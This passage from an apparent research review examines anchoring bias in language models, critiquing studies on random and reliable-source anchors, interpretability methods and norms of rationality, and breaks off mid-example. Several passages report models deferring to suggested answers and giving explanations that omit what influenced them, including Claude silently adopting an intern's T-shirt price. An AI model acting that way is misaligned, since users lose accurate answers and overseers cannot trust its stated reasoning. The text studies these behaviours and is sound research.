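Suppose that someone's belief about a river's length follows a bell curve centred on 2,000 miles, with a standard deviation of 400 miles. A friend then says that the river is 3,000 miles long, and the friend's errors on such questions have a standard deviation of 300 miles. By the formula for *w\**, the best weight on an anchor, the friend's number deserves a weight of

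$$w^{*} = \frac{400^2}{400^2 + 300^2} = 0.64$$

and the best estimate is

$$0.64 \times 3{,}000 + 0.36 \times 2{,}000 = 2{,}640 \text{ miles}$$

Now suppose that the 3,000 comes from a slot machine. The machine is as likely to stop on 3,000 if the river is short as if it is long, so Bayes' rule leaves the belief where it was:

$$P(\text{length} \mid 3{,}000) = \frac{P(3{,}000 \mid \text{length}) \, P(\text{length})}{P(3{,}000)} = P(\text{length})$$

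A random number is a source with infinite variance in the formula for *w\**, so its weight is zero. The table shows the best estimates for people who begin with different degrees of certainty that the river is about 2,000 miles long.

| Standard deviation of the prior belief | Weight on the friend's 3,000 | Best estimate after the friend's 3,000 | Best estimate after the slot machine's 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
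| 30 miles | 0.01 | 2,010 | 2,000 |
| 400 miles | 0.64 | 2,640 | 2,000 |
| 900 miles | 0.90 | 2,900 | 2,000 |

Someone who is unsure of an answer should adjust their estimate a lot toward a number suggested by a friend, but ignore one from a slot machine. Someone who nearly knows the answer should ignore both, so testing them on familiar facts can't show whether they tell good sources from bad ones.

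### Forecasts from other players

Most of the anchors in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2024) were good evidence. Lou and Sun gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o 62 questions from Play the Future, a prediction game that Taha Yasseri and Jannie Reher had earlier used to study anchoring in people. One question asks for the temperature in Ottawa at 1 pm on Sunday. All three versions of it included the temperature from the Sunday before, 68°F, and two also included another player's prediction, either 60°F or 76°F. Each model answered every version 30 times.

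The anchors were predictions like these in 12 questions and facts in the other 42, such as a share's lowest or highest price on a recent day. Across the 54 questions and three models, the higher anchor went with the higher average answer in all but 11 of 162 comparisons. Nine of the exceptions came from GPT-3.5, and Lou and Sun conclude that anchors bias stronger models more consistently. GPT-4's average anchoring index was about 0.45, compared with 0.61 for the people in the earlier study.

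The Ottawa predictions were 16 degrees apart, and GPT-4o's average answers were 15.3 degrees apart, which gives an index of 0.96. That could be close to ideal. If last week's temperature typically misses this week's by 10 degrees and a good forecaster misses by 3, the best weight on the forecast is

$$\frac{10^2}{10^2 + 3^2} \approx 0.92$$

GPT-4's forecasts moved much less on a question about Tesla's share price the following Tuesday. The anchors were the previous Tuesday's low and high, which were $17.55 apart, but its average forecasts differed by only $4.20. GPT-4 already had the 1 pm price from the previous Tuesday, so that day's low or high added little. It is sensible to give more weight to another player's forecast than to a nearly redundant fact, though nobody told the models how good the other players' forecasts were.

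Lou and Sun told the models that the hint came from an expert and asked them to ignore it. For GPT-4o, the median shift on the 12 prediction questions was about 95 percent of the gap between the anchors without this instruction and 97 percent with it. GPT-4o's failure to ignore the hint is harder to defend, because a user is entitled to ask for an estimate that leaves a forecast out. Asking the models to reason step by step, state general principles first or reflect on their answers didn't help much either.

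When shown both predictions at once, GPT-4 apparently averaged them, which brings back its original answer only when the predictions lie on opposite sides of it. For Ottawa, it answered 68.5°F, almost exactly what it had said with neither prediction. On another question, its original answer was 234,700. One prediction raised that to about 523,000, the other raised it to about 382,000, and the two together raised it to about 454,000.

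The remaining eight questions don't test irrelevant anchors, although Lou and Sun describe them as having irrelevant hints. In one, the models had to predict how many upvotes a post would get. The irrelevant hint was the forum's number of subscribers, which appeared in every condition. The anchors were the lowest and highest numbers of upvotes among the last ten posts, which are relevant to the prediction.

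### Fjords and pelicans

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) includes numbers that are irrelevant to the questions. Its dataset, SynAnchors, has 60 questions in the style of Jacowitz and Kahneman. For example, a model has to say whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, then estimate how many it has. Another 40 questions each follow an irrelevant statement about a slot machine, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about the weight of a pelican in kilograms. DeepSeek-R1 wrote most of the questions, and people chose ones that common models were unlikely to answer correctly.

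Most models answered each version 100 times. Huang and colleagues counted a model as anchored on a comparison question if its answers after the high and low anchors differed significantly and the anchoring index was above 0.4. For the slot-machine questions, they required a significant difference between answers with and without the slot machine, and an average change of more than 20 percent. These are the results for seven of the eleven models:

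| Model | Anchoring index, comparison questions | Comparison questions anchored | Slot-machine questions anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.50 | 50% | 61% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.62 | 48% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.39 | 38% | 29% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.48 | 48% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.28 | 32% | 15% |
| Qwen3 235B (reasoning) | 0.32 | 33% | 5% |

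The smallest models followed the slot machine's number on more questions than they followed the number in the comparison. The larger models followed the comparison number more often, and Qwen3 235B hardly followed the slot machine's number at all. The two columns use different questions and thresholds, so they can't be compared exactly, but we would expect this pattern if larger models were better at telling which numbers matter. Mentioning 2,500 in a question about fjords is at least weak evidence that 2,500 is a conceivable number of fjords.

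The slot-machine measure probably makes the small models look worse than they are. It ignores the direction of a change, so moving away from the slot machine's number counts as much as moving towards it, and ordinary randomness adds to it too. If a model's answers have a standard deviation of 30 percent around the same average in both conditions, two of them will typically differ by

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi}} \times 30\% \approx 34\%$$

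with no anchoring at all. Huang and colleagues reduce this problem by discarding the highest and lowest 15 percent of answers, and the significance test keeps pure noise from counting as anchoring. But for an erratic model, a small real shift plus a lot of noise can pass both thresholds.

Huang and colleagues conclude that reasoning offers some protection. The two reasoning models had the lowest overall rates, 22 and 25 percent, but GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, was close behind at 27 percent and did slightly better than DeepSeek-R1 on the slot-machine questions. The models also differ in training and knowledge. When Kraishan compared models within the same family, longer reasoning did not reliably help. Huang and colleagues also tried to add reasoning by making models set out a standard for their answers first. This lowered Llama 3.1 8B's overall rate from 35 to 25 percent but left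 Qwen2.5 7B's at about 40.

### Consistent shifts and large shifts

Lou and Sun found that anchors bias stronger models more consistently, but Huang and colleagues found that stronger models are less anchored. Both can be true because Lou and Sun measured whether answers moved toward the anchor, while Huang and colleagues measured how often answers moved a long way.

GPT-4 and GPT-4o often gave the same answer 30 times in a row, so even a small shift was easy to detect and nearly always went the same way. GPT-3.5's answers varied so much that chance sometimes reversed the direction of the shift. But on about two-thirds of the 42 questions with factual anchors, GPT-3.5 moved further in the direction of the anchors than either of the other models. On one question, the anchors were 22 units apart, and the average answers differed by 19.3 for GPT-3.5, 3.1 for GPT-4 and 1.6 for GPT-4o. Lou and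 Sun's own figures for factual anchors therefore mostly agree with Huang and colleagues on the size of the shifts.

The two experiments also used different anchors. A capable model should follow a good forecast and ignore a number from a slot machine, so it can look very anchored in one experiment and hardly anchored in the other while reasoning the same way in both. Counting how often a model changes its answer can't separate good judgment from bad unless the experiment also controls how informative the number is.

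### Confidence and the slot machine

In *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, Owusu and Feldman (2026) tested which of a model's answers shift when it is given a number from a slot machine. They used 50 questions from Open Anchoring Quest, a dataset of human anchoring data published by Röseler and colleagues. They tested six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, three from the Llama family and three from the Qwen family. Each family included a base model, a version fine-tuned to follow instructions, and a version trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

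The models didn't write answers. For each question, Owusu and Feldman calculated how probable the model found each of nine possible answers, then repeated this after a sentence saying that a slot machine had stopped on a low or a high number. They measured the change by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the changes in the nine probabilities:

$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{9} \left| P(y_i \mid \text{no anchor}) - P(y_i \mid \text{anchor}) \right|$$

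If the probability of one answer falls from 50 to 40 percent, that of another rises from 20 to 30 percent, and the rest stay the same, the distance is 0.10. A model's confidence was the probability of its most likely answer before the slot machine was introduced.

More confident answers moved less in response to the slot machine. In the pooled analysis, each additional standard deviation of confidence was associated with a decrease of 0.037 in the distance (*p* = 0.001). Once confidence was taken into account, the accuracy of the model's original estimate made no significant difference. Both results held when Owusu and Feldman repeated the analysis with 99 questions. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) interprets them as showing that anchoring is a failure of robustness and not simply of knowledge.

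Under the formula for *w\**, a number should get more weight when you are less sure. The formula also explains why accuracy doesn't matter. People can't see their own errors, so they have to weight new evidence by how sure they feel. Someone who is sure of a wrong answer will give little weight to a friend's correction, which is reasonable given what they believe. The models responded to a slot machine's number roughly as a reasonable person would respond to a weak source, which was a mistake because that number deserves no weight however unsure they are.

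But almost any influence on the probabilities would produce the same link with confidence. Suppose that reading "79" triples a model's preference for the answer "79" relative to every other answer. If the model had given that answer a probability of 10 percent, it rises to

$$\frac{3 \times 0.10}{3 \times 0.10 + 0.90} = 0.25$$

and the distance is 0.15. If the model was confident of another answer and had given "79" only 1 percent, the same tripling raises it to about 3 percent, and the distance is 0.02. So the link with confidence doesn't show that the models were weighing the slot machine's number as evidence. They may just have been repeating it.

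Repetition is a serious possibility here because the example Owusu and Feldman print includes both anchors among the answer options. The question is how old Mahatma Gandhi was when he died, the slot machine stops on 64 or 79, and the options are 64, 67, 70, 72, 74, 76, 77, 78 and 79. Language models often repeat what they have just read, as Codex did with useless lines of code. A model that favours "79" only because it appears in the prompt will seem to have raised its estimate of Gandhi's age.

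The probabilities of the neighbouring answers could help to settle this. If 79 raises the model's estimate of Gandhi's age at death, 77 and 78 should also become more likely relative to 64 and 67. If the model is only repeating a token, 79 should become more likely and the probabilities of the other answers should all fall by the same proportion. Removing the anchors from the list of options would be an even simpler check.

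High anchors moved the probabilities more than low ones, as Jacowitz and Kahneman had found with people. This comparison isn't quite fair if the anchors are at different distances from the model's estimate without an anchor. Gandhi died at 78, so the high anchor in the example is off by one year and the low one by 14. The low anchors also had less consistent effects on the models fine-tuned to follow instructions. Estimates from the Llama version moved towards the low anchor 64 percent of the time, and those from the Qwen version only 50 percent, which is no better than chance. In those cases the distance may reflect instability rather than anchoring.

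### The same number from two sources

A model's knowledge can hide any difference between the effects of good and bad sources on its answers. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), the median anchoring index of gpt-oss-120b was exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented quantities. According to the study, separating bias from a sensible use of information would require questions whose answers the model partly knows.

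Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, comes closest to the comparison between the friend and the slot machine. The experiment has 50 factual questions, 30 from SynAnchors and 20 new ones. The anchors are always 1.5 times the true value and the true value divided by 1.5. In one condition, the prompt says that the number came from an unrelated random-number generator and asks whether the answer is higher or lower. In the other, the same number comes from "a reliable reference source". Jhang measures the effect with an anchoring index based on logarithms:

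$$\text{index} = \frac{\ln(\text{estimate after high anchor}) - \ln(\text{estimate after low anchor})}{\ln(\text{high anchor}) - \ln(\text{low anchor})}$$

If the true value is 1,000, the anchors are 1,500 and about 667. A model that answers 1,100 after the high anchor and 900 after the low one has an index of 0.25. Because the index uses logarithms, a doubling counts the same for a bird's weight as for a city's population.

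The table shows the indices when each model gave a single answer. The second column comes from a small trial run and gives the share of 20 unanchored estimates that showed the model had already learned the true value.

| Model | Already knew the answer (trial) | Index, random number | Index, reliable source | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 80% | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.46 (0.29 to 0.66) |
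| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 70% | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.47 (0.34 to 0.61) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 85% | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.18 (0.04 to 0.31) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | 80% | 0.03 | 0.01 | −0.03 (−0.24 to 0.12) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 40% | 0.04 | −0.02 | −0.04 (−1.29 to 1.10) |
| Qwen3-8B | 15% | 0.95 | −0.37 | −1.32 (−2.83 to 0.06) |

(The figures for gpt-oss-120b don't subtract exactly because the index for the reliable source leaves out one incomplete question.)

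GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 ignored the random numbers and gave the reliable source a weight of nearly one half, as a good reasoner should. Comparing the two conditions shows that knowledge alone can't explain why they ignored the random numbers, because the same numbers moved their answers to the same questions when the source was better. Gemini 3.8 Flash with high reasoning ignored both sources, which may only mean that it knew the answers.

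GPT-6.1 Sol may even have given the reliable source too much weight. If the main questions were as familiar to it as those in the trial, it could have answered about 80 percent of them correctly on its own. If it had ignored the source on those and followed it completely on the rest, its index would have been 0.20, less than half of what Jhang found. So it probably gave up some correct answers because a supposedly reliable source contradicted them. That is reasonable for someone who trusts a reference work more than their own memory, but the model may also have been deferring to the source, as Claude did when it adopted an intern's price for a T-shirt.

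The results for gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B are too imprecise to show much. Each index depends on one answer per condition, and an answer that is wrong by a factor of ten changes that question's index by

$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 2.25} \approx 2.8$$

so a few wild guesses can swamp the average. Qwen3-8B's index of 0.95 for random numbers looks like extreme anchoring, but its 95 percent interval runs from −0.23 to 2.23.

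Jhang mainly wanted to know whether models do better when they give five estimates with weights, which a program then averages. This format didn't reliably reduce anchoring. The index for random numbers fell from 0.95 to 0.34 in Qwen3-8B but rose from 0.04 to 0.20 in gpt-oss-120b. The format did make the results for gpt-oss-120b much more precise. The interval for random numbers was 0.03 to 0.42, so they probably do influence this model a little. With this format, all six indices were higher for the reliable source than for the random number, although three of the differences could be due to chance.

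Jhang published the plan for the experiment in October 2026, before collecting the main data, but most of the anchoring tests stopped counting as formal tests after the trial run, often because the model knew too many of the answers or the sample was too small. The published plan therefore lends only limited support to the table. The random-number index was still formally tested only for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b, and neither test found a significant effect. For Claude, the interval of −0.07 to 0.10 rules out an index close to the 0.36 from the wheel of fortune. The differences between the two sources are descriptive for every model.

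Jhang names AnchorBench, a 2026 benchmark by Yiderigun Borjigin and colleagues, as the closest earlier work. AnchorBench also separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones, and it compares different ways an anchor can enter the prompt.

### Whether a number in a prompt can be presumed to matter

Thorstad's relevance objection is that a model may reasonably assume that whatever is in its prompt bears on the question. An experiment answers this objection only if it gives the model a reason to think the number is irrelevant. Drawing the number at random isn't enough. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), eight models graded written answers after seeing low scores that the researchers had generated at random but presented as genuine earlier evaluations. Seven of the eight gave lower grades as a result, as would a human examiner who trusted a colleague's marks. The paper acknowledges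 that this doesn't show that models knowingly follow random values.

Saying that a number came from a slot machine is a much better answer, because a model should stop presuming that the number is relevant when the prompt says it has nothing to do with the question. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 evidently can drop that presumption, so Thorstad's defence isn't needed for them on this task. Other models drop it only partly. In *Don't Look at the Numbers* (2026), three models that score images responded differently to the same number depending on how the prompt introduced it, but the number still shifted their scores under all four wordings.

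A defender of these models could reply that there was some reason to doubt the numbers were random. Jhang's "random" numbers were always within a factor of 1.5 of the truth, and the slot machine in the question about Gandhi stopped on plausible ages. A real random-number generator with a wide range would mostly produce useless numbers, such as 4 or 90,000. Someone did choose these numbers with the answers in mind, and a model trained on a lot of psychology might infer this.

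Suspicion can justify only a small shift, though. Take the person who thinks the river is about 2,000 miles long, give or take 400, and who would give a friend's number a weight of 0.64. If they think there is a 10 percent chance that the "slot machine" number really comes from someone as reliable as the friend, they should give it a weight of roughly

$$0.10 \times 0.64 \approx 0.06$$

An index of 0.36 would be justified only if they thought the label was more likely false than true. If a model's reply to a user accepted the label as true but its estimate still moved that far, the shift would be a mistake.

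It is unclear whether the models in the two slot-machine experiments moved further toward the anchor than a suspicion that the number was informative would justify, because neither the total variation distance nor Huang and colleagues' average change can be converted into a weight on the anchor. A slot-machine number that the model isn't asked to compare with anything is also an incidental anchor, the kind that affects people least. If small models reliably follow such numbers, repetition is a more likely explanation than a bias inherited from human writing, because people mostly don't follow them.

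Researchers could remove most of the remaining doubt by having the model generate the number itself. Many models can run code, so researchers could ask one to run a program that picks a random whole number between 1 and a million, then ask whether a river's length in miles is above or below that number. The model would have written the program and seen the result, so it would have no reason to treat the number as a deliberate hint.

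## Evidence from inside the model

A model might estimate a river's length at 2,000 miles, then raise its estimate to 2,600 after seeing a random-number program return 3,000. Raising the estimate is a mistake, but the new estimate doesn't show how the model made it. The model may have started at 3,000 and worked down, averaged the two numbers, or recalled longer rivers than it otherwise would have. Psychologists had the same difficulty with people and turned to process tracing, such as asking people to think aloud. Researchers can go further with an open-weight model because they can read every number in its calculation and change any of them.

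### What adjustment would look like in a model

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 3.1 8B). Each layer has two main parts: attention, which carries information from one token's position to another, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each position separately. The numbers at every stage are called the model's activations.

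To show that a model adjusts from an anchor in Tversky and Kahneman's sense, researchers would have to find a value near the anchor in its early activations and values further away in later ones. They would also have to show that changing an early value changes the answer. None of the studies described below did this.

The fixed number of layers also limits how a model could adjust away from an anchor. A model that answers immediately uses the same 32 layers for each token, however far the anchor is from the truth and however serious an error would be. The people Lieder and colleagues tested adjusted further when errors were penalized more heavily, but a model can take extra steps only by writing more tokens before it answers.

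### Crediting parts of the prompt

A first step is to measure how much an anchor changes the probability of each possible answer. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) did this with six small open models. The prompts resembled the wheel-of-fortune question but asked about other groups of United Nations members, such as Asian or French-speaking countries. Valencia-Clavijo calculated the probability of every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and used these to calculate an average estimate. Each of the five questions had two pairs of anchors, with the anchors in a pair 55 points apart, which gave ten comparisons per model. The average estimate was higher after the higher anchor in 58 of the 60 comparisons.

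Valencia-Clavijo also calculated how much of an answer's probability to credit to the anchor, by removing parts of the prompt. The calculation uses natural logarithms of probabilities, so a rise of 0.69 means that the probability doubles. Suppose that a prompt has only two parts, an anchor and a question, and that the log-probability of the answer "60%" is:

| Parts included | Log-probability of "60%" |
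|---|---|
| Neither | −6 |
| Anchor only | −5 |
| Question only | −4 |
| Both | −2 |

Adding the anchor raises the log-probability by 1 when the question is missing and by 2 when it is present, so the anchor's credit is the average:

$$\frac{(-5 - (-6)) + (-2 - (-4))}{2} = 1.5$$

The question's credit is 2.5 by the same method, and the two credits add up to the total rise of 4.

With two parts, this average is both the Shapley value and the Banzhaf value, two measures of influence from game theory. Valencia-Clavijo's prompts had four parts, so the anchor could be added to eight combinations of the other three. The paper calls the result a Shapley value, but its formula weights all eight combinations equally, which makes it a Banzhaf value. A Shapley value would give more weight to the combinations with none or all of the other parts.

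Averaged over each model's ten comparisons, the results were:

| Model | Rise in estimate (points) | Anchoring index | Extra credit to the high anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 24.3 | 0.44 | 1.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 22.4 | 0.41 | 0.3 |
| Falcon-RW 1B | 21.4 | 0.39 | 0.0 |
| GPT-2 | 10.6 | 0.19 | 0.1 |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 7.4 | 0.13 | −0.2 |
| Phi-2 | 5.6 | 0.10 | 0.6 |

Valencia-Clavijo treats extra credit to the high anchor as evidence of anchoring, and combines it with the shift in estimates to rank the models. Phi-2 ranks among the three most biased, although its estimates moved least. But the credit is an average over all 101 possible answers, so it doesn't show whether the anchor raised or lowered the estimate. If "65" made every percentage twice as likely as "10" did, the credit would rise by 0.69 but the estimate would stay the same.

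The main significance test has a similar flaw, because it checks whether the average log-probability of the 101 answers changed. By that test, a 53-point rise in one of Llama 2's estimates was not significant, while a 1.5-point rise in one of Phi-2's was. The shifts in the estimates are therefore better evidence than the credits or the tests. Comparing the anchor's credit for high answers with its credit for low ones would be more informative.

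Valencia-Clavijo makes no claim about mechanism. Removing parts of a prompt can show that a number affected the output, but not how the model processed it.

### Restoring one activation at a time

Activation patching tests which activations an answer depends on. Huang and colleagues used it on the version of Llama 3.1 8B that follows instructions, running the model three times:

1. The model reads the whole prompt, including the anchor, and the researchers save its activations.
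2. The model reads the prompt again, but the researchers add random noise to certain tokens, such as the anchor, the words "higher" and "lower", and the subject of the question. This changes the probabilities of the next token.
3. The researchers repeat the noisy run but restore one saved activation, at one token and one layer. If the probabilities move back towards those of the first run, the answer depends on that activation.

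They measured the recovery with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ:

$$\text{recovery} = D_{KL}(P_{\text{clean}} \parallel P_{\text{noisy}}) - D_{KL}(P_{\text{clean}} \parallel P_{\text{restored}})$$

If noise produces a divergence of 2.0 and restoring one activation lowers it to 0.5, the recovery is 1.5. The restoration step makes this evidence of a cause. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) uses a method that takes less compute but omits that step, so it describes its results as correlational.

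Huang and colleagues tested ten questions on which models had been anchored, six that asked for a comparison with the anchor and four that followed an irrelevant number. In the comparison questions, the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only before the middle layers, and even there their influence was not clearly stronger than that of the question's subject. The model's own reply of "Higher" or "Lower" hardly mattered. Irrelevant numbers had less influence than the question's subject and rarely mattered in later layers. They conclude that anchoring is shallow and happens mainly while the model is still combining tokens into meaningful units.

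The experiment by Huang and colleagues may show when information leaves the anchor rather than when it changes the estimate. Attention carries information from the token where it first appears to later positions. Once the anchor's value has reached the position where the model produces its answer, restoring the activations at the anchor's own position will do little, even if later layers are still using the value. Huang and colleagues reported only averages that include the answer position, not separate results for it.

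Adding noise to a number tests only whether the number affects the estimate, not whether it pulls the estimate towards itself. Replacing a low anchor with a high one would test for this pull directly.

### Pathways from the slot machine to the answer

*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, by Owusu and Feldman with Sarah Wiegreffe, uses a better comparison. The set-up resembles Owusu and Feldman's earlier slot-machine test, but it has 100 questions with lettered options in varying order. The control prompt replaced the slot machine's number with a string of X's that had the same number of tokens. The researchers tested the base and instruction-following versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

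Their measure was the correct option's lead over the anchor's option, in the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. They wanted to know which connections inside the model reduced this lead when the number appeared. Testing every connection by activation patching would take far too many runs, so they used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each change:

$$\text{estimated effect} \approx \text{change in activation} \times \text{sensitivity of the lead to that activation}$$

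If the anchor raises an activation from 2.0 to 2.5, and the lead falls by 0.8 for each unit of increase, the estimated effect on the lead is −0.4. One calculation gives this sensitivity for every activation in the model. The estimate assumes that the effect is proportional to the change in activation, which is often wrong for large changes. The most accurate version therefore averages the sensitivity over several points between the control and anchored prompts.

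The researchers then tested the estimates by intervening in the model. They ran the control prompt, kept the highest-ranked connections as they were, and gave everything else the activations from the anchored prompt. Suppose that the lead is 3 in the control run and 1 in the anchored run. If it is 2.8 when only the chosen connections keep their control values, those connections recover

$$\frac{2.8 - 1}{3 - 1} = 0.9$$

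of the difference. The table shows the results for the top 5 percent of connections. Random sets of the same size recovered almost nothing.

| Model | Anchoring index (approximate) | Recovered, low anchor | Recovered, high anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 0.25 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-following | 0.34 | 0.89 | 1.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-following | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.86 |

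The indices can be calculated from the reported shifts in the average estimate. Llama's indices are only slightly above the 0.06 that a mild suspicion about the slot machine could justify, but Qwen's are far above it.

Most of the top connections linked one attention component to another, as did about 95 percent of all connections in the models. Connections between attention and feed-forward components made up 4 to 5 percent of the total but 18 to 31 percent of the top group. It makes sense that attention is involved, since the number has to get from the first sentence to the answer, but the study doesn't identify what any component does with the number. In Llama, the important connections began mostly in the earlier layers, which fits the results of Huang and colleagues. In Qwen, they began in the middle and later layers, so anchoring is not shallow in every model.

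Low and high anchors shared about two-thirds of their top connections, and connections chosen for one usually worked for the other. But the rankings were unreliable for small sets. In the instruction-following Llama, the top 5 percent for low anchors recovered 0.41 of the low anchor's effect, while the top 5 percent for high anchors recovered 0.81. In the instruction-following Qwen, the same swap overshot the full effect by 74 percent. The study's summary scores, which are all above 0.9 for its best method, count any overshoot as perfect recovery.

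These pathways could reflect simple matching. The models answered with letters, so they couldn't just repeat the slot machine's number, but they could look for the option that matched it. The measure compares only the correct option and the anchor's option, so it would pick up matching just as well as a changed belief about the quantity. Removing the anchor from the options would also help distinguish the two.

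### Stray numbers and suggested answers

Inside a model, the influence of a random number may differ from deference to a user. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied misleading cues in multiple-choice questions, such as a user's remark that the answer is C or a fake earlier answer from the model itself. They compared a model's activations when it gave in to a cue and when it resisted. The average difference defines a direction, and subtracting that direction from the activations weakens the cue's effect. In five instruction-following models, this corrected 7 to 20 percent of the answers that the cues had made wrong, compared with under 5 percent when subtracting a random direction.

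The base version of Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer to match these cues only 11 times, compared with about 5,950 times for the instruction-following version. Three of the other four base models also rarely did so, with Qwen2.5 7B the exception. But low slot-machine numbers lowered the base Llama's average estimate on 98 of 100 questions, and high ones raised it on 87. This suggests that anchoring on numbers can arise in pretraining, while following suggested answers mostly comes from later training. The comparison is rough, because Gupta and colleagues counted only complete changes of answer, and the base Llama's numerical shifts were small.

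Gupta and colleagues also found that a user's suggestion and a fake earlier answer corresponded to different directions, which were partly opposed in Llama. A model that follows both may therefore do so for different reasons.

Researchers can easily mistake what such a direction represents. *CogBias* trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to recognise several biases, including a group of judgment biases that contains anchoring. The first probes were more than 99 percent accurate, but they had only learned to detect an instruction to think carefully, which appeared only in the unbiased prompts. The researchers then added an instruction endorsing mental shortcuts to one kind of prompt and an instruction warning against them to the other. The new probes were 99.8 percent accurate for judgment biases, but they could still succeed by recognising which instruction the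 prompt contained. Subtracting the resulting directions reduced biased answers by 26 to 32 percent, only 1.6 percent more than subtracting random or unrelated directions did.

### Written reasoning as a trace

A reasoning model's written steps look like the think-aloud reports that Epley and Gilovich collected. Suppose a model writes, "2,500 fjords seems too high, so perhaps 1,800, or more likely 1,700," and answers 1,700. These steps describe anchoring and adjustment, but the model's training data includes many people describing estimates this way. The model might have answered 1,700 without these steps.

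A model's explanation can also leave out what influenced its answer, so an anchor may have had an effect even if the explanation doesn't mention it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Claude likewise justified a $160 price for a T-shirt without mentioning that an intern had suggested it.

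Huang and colleagues used another language model to check how often DeepSeek-R1's reasoning mentioned the anchor. The reasoning mentioned it less often on questions where R1 was not anchored, and the researchers suggest that other information dilutes the anchor as the model reasons. But R1 may have learned more about the subjects of those questions, which would make it less likely to discuss the anchor or follow it.

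Written reasoning has one advantage over a person's report because researchers can edit it. They could change "1,800" to "1,200" in the example and let the model continue. If it still answered 1,700, the intermediate number probably didn't matter. If its answers followed the edited number, the written step would be part of the process that produces the answer. Researchers could also stop the reasoning after each sentence and ask for an estimate. If the model adjusts from the anchor, these estimates should start near it and move away, and they should end further away when the model has more room to reason.

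### What a pathway leaves open

Patching would also find a pathway from the prompt to the answer when a model correctly uses a number from a reliable source. The slot-machine effect therefore counts as an error because of what the prompt says about the number, not because the pathway exists. Comparing how the model processes the same number from a reliable source and from a random one would be more useful, because it could show where the model takes the source into account or fails to.

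The pathways also do not show that models anchor as people do. Researchers could investigate this by adapting Mussweiler and Strack's test of selective accessibility. They would check whether a high anchor for the price of a car raises the probability the model assigns to the names of expensive brands, and whether suppressing the activations responsible lowers the model's estimate.

A search found no comparable work on the availability heuristic. *CogBias* lists availability among the biases it doesn't cover. One of its instructions mentions that vivid or recent events are easier to recall, but the tasks that follow test whether the order of two items affects which one a model chooses. If a model recalls painters from one of two countries more easily, researchers could weaken the activations that help it recall them, without changing the question. They could then check whether the model judges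 that group to be smaller.

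## What the attempts teach about standards of rationality

Even a complete account of how a model processes a number wouldn't show whether the number should have influenced the answer as much as it did. Anyone who calls the influence a bias has to say how much would have been right, and why that standard fits the question. Psychologists argued about such standards for decades before anyone gave their questions to language models.

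### The dispute over norms

Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, complains that researchers on heuristics and biases choose a convenient rule of probability and then write a story around it, as if the story made no difference. A working statistician would first study the story and decide what assumptions it supports, then build a model. In the Linda problem, the rule is that Linda can't be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller. Gigerenzer replies that people have to work out what the question means. "Probable" can mean "plausible", and in studies he cites, 20 to 50 percent of participants seemed to take "Linda is a bank teller" to imply that she isn't an active feminist. He adds that some statisticians apply probability only to repeated events, so they would not apply the rule to one person.

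Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, call this last position "normative agnosticism" and find it far too permissive. They argue that someone who gives a probability of 99 percent both to an event and to its not happening has made a mistake, whatever statisticians think about single events. They also point out that the objection doesn't apply to most of their work, including availability and anchoring. For example, anyone can count the words with K in third place or the African members of the United Nations. They say that only two of the twelve biases in their 1974 article involve the probabilities of single events, while Gigerenzer counts five out of thirteen.

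The reply counters the argument about single events, but a true value alone is not a standard of reasoning. To call an estimate irrational, a critic also needs to know what information the person had.

The philosopher Peter Vranas, in *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky*, thinks the two sides are closer than they seem. On his reading, Gigerenzer accepts that there are standards for judging single cases and objects only that researchers have assumed them dogmatically. That objection applies to Lin and Ng's expectation that a model that had learned the base rates would guess uniformly.

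A test of a language model shows how much the wording can matter. Mukherjee and Chang (2024), in *Heuristic Reasoning in AI*, gave a model a short paragraph about some interest, such as a hobby. They asked whether its author was more likely to be a person with a certain occupation, or a person with that occupation and that interest. The model chose the second option in 96 percent of trials, which breaks the same rule as in the Linda problem. But suppose that the paragraph is about sailing, that one accountant in ten sails, and that a sailing accountant has a 50 percent chance of writing such a paragraph while any other accountant has a 1 percent chance. Then

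$$P(\text{paragraph} \mid \text{accountant who sails}) = 0.50$$

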